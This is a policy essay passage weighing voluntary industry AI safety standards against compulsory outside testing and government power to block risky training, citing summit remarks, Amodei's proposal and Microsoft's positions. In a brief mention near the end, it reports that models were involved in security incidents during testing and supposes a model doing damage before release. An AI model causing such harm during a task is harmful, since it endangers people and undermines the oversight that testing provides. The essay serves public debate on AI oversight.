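According to Digital Watch, an audience member at the Indian summit asked how the public could know that an industry-led programme wouldn't just choose whatever satisfied companies cheaply, and doubted that governments had the skills to audit it. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind replied that regulators wouldn't accept very abstract standards as proof that a company had complied with the law. Her reply is reassuring only if regulators can recognise a weak standard, which the questioner doubted. Craig Deckard was on the panel but didn't respond to the question.

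### The case for compulsory outside testing

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a more demanding proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for a law that would require leading AI developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their laboratories. The law would also let the government block risky training. It would cover Anthropic, so Amodei has an interest in its design too.

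Craig Deckard also wants governments and outside experts to take part in testing. But she talks about partnership, and doesn't say in either interview whether a government should be able to stop a release. A company can leave a voluntary partnership, or ignore a bad result because a competitor is about to launch. At the Indian summit, Barnhart said that protections against the most extreme risks can be expensive, so companies need to act together. A legal requirement would achieve this more reliably than a voluntary standard, because no company could save money by opting out.

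The best argument against compulsory testing comes from Craig Deckard's point about rigour, since passing a test that doesn't measure the right thing gives false confidence. The experts also warned her that early choices about testing can be hard to reverse. The cost to small companies is a weaker objection because Amodei's proposal is for the leading laboratories. A law could require outside testing and let a technical body update the methods, which would fit her idea of a flexible framework quite well.

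Her second question offers a choice between checks before and after release, which is too simple if a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. Amodei's proposal covers this earlier stage because it would let the government intervene during training.

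Microsoft's own proposals in 2024 were also firmer than what Craig Deckard said in her interviews. Microsoft's *Global Governance* suggested that governments require developers to notify them about highly capable models. It also proposed licensing the companies that supply computing power and having them help verify that developers met international safety standards. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported that Smith had more recently called for "real and effective safety standards" and that the company's Microsoft AI division had released a draft code of conduct on keeping humans in control. These are company positions rather than statements by Craig Deckard, but the 2024 proposals show that Microsoft was willing to support some binding rules before she gave the interviews.
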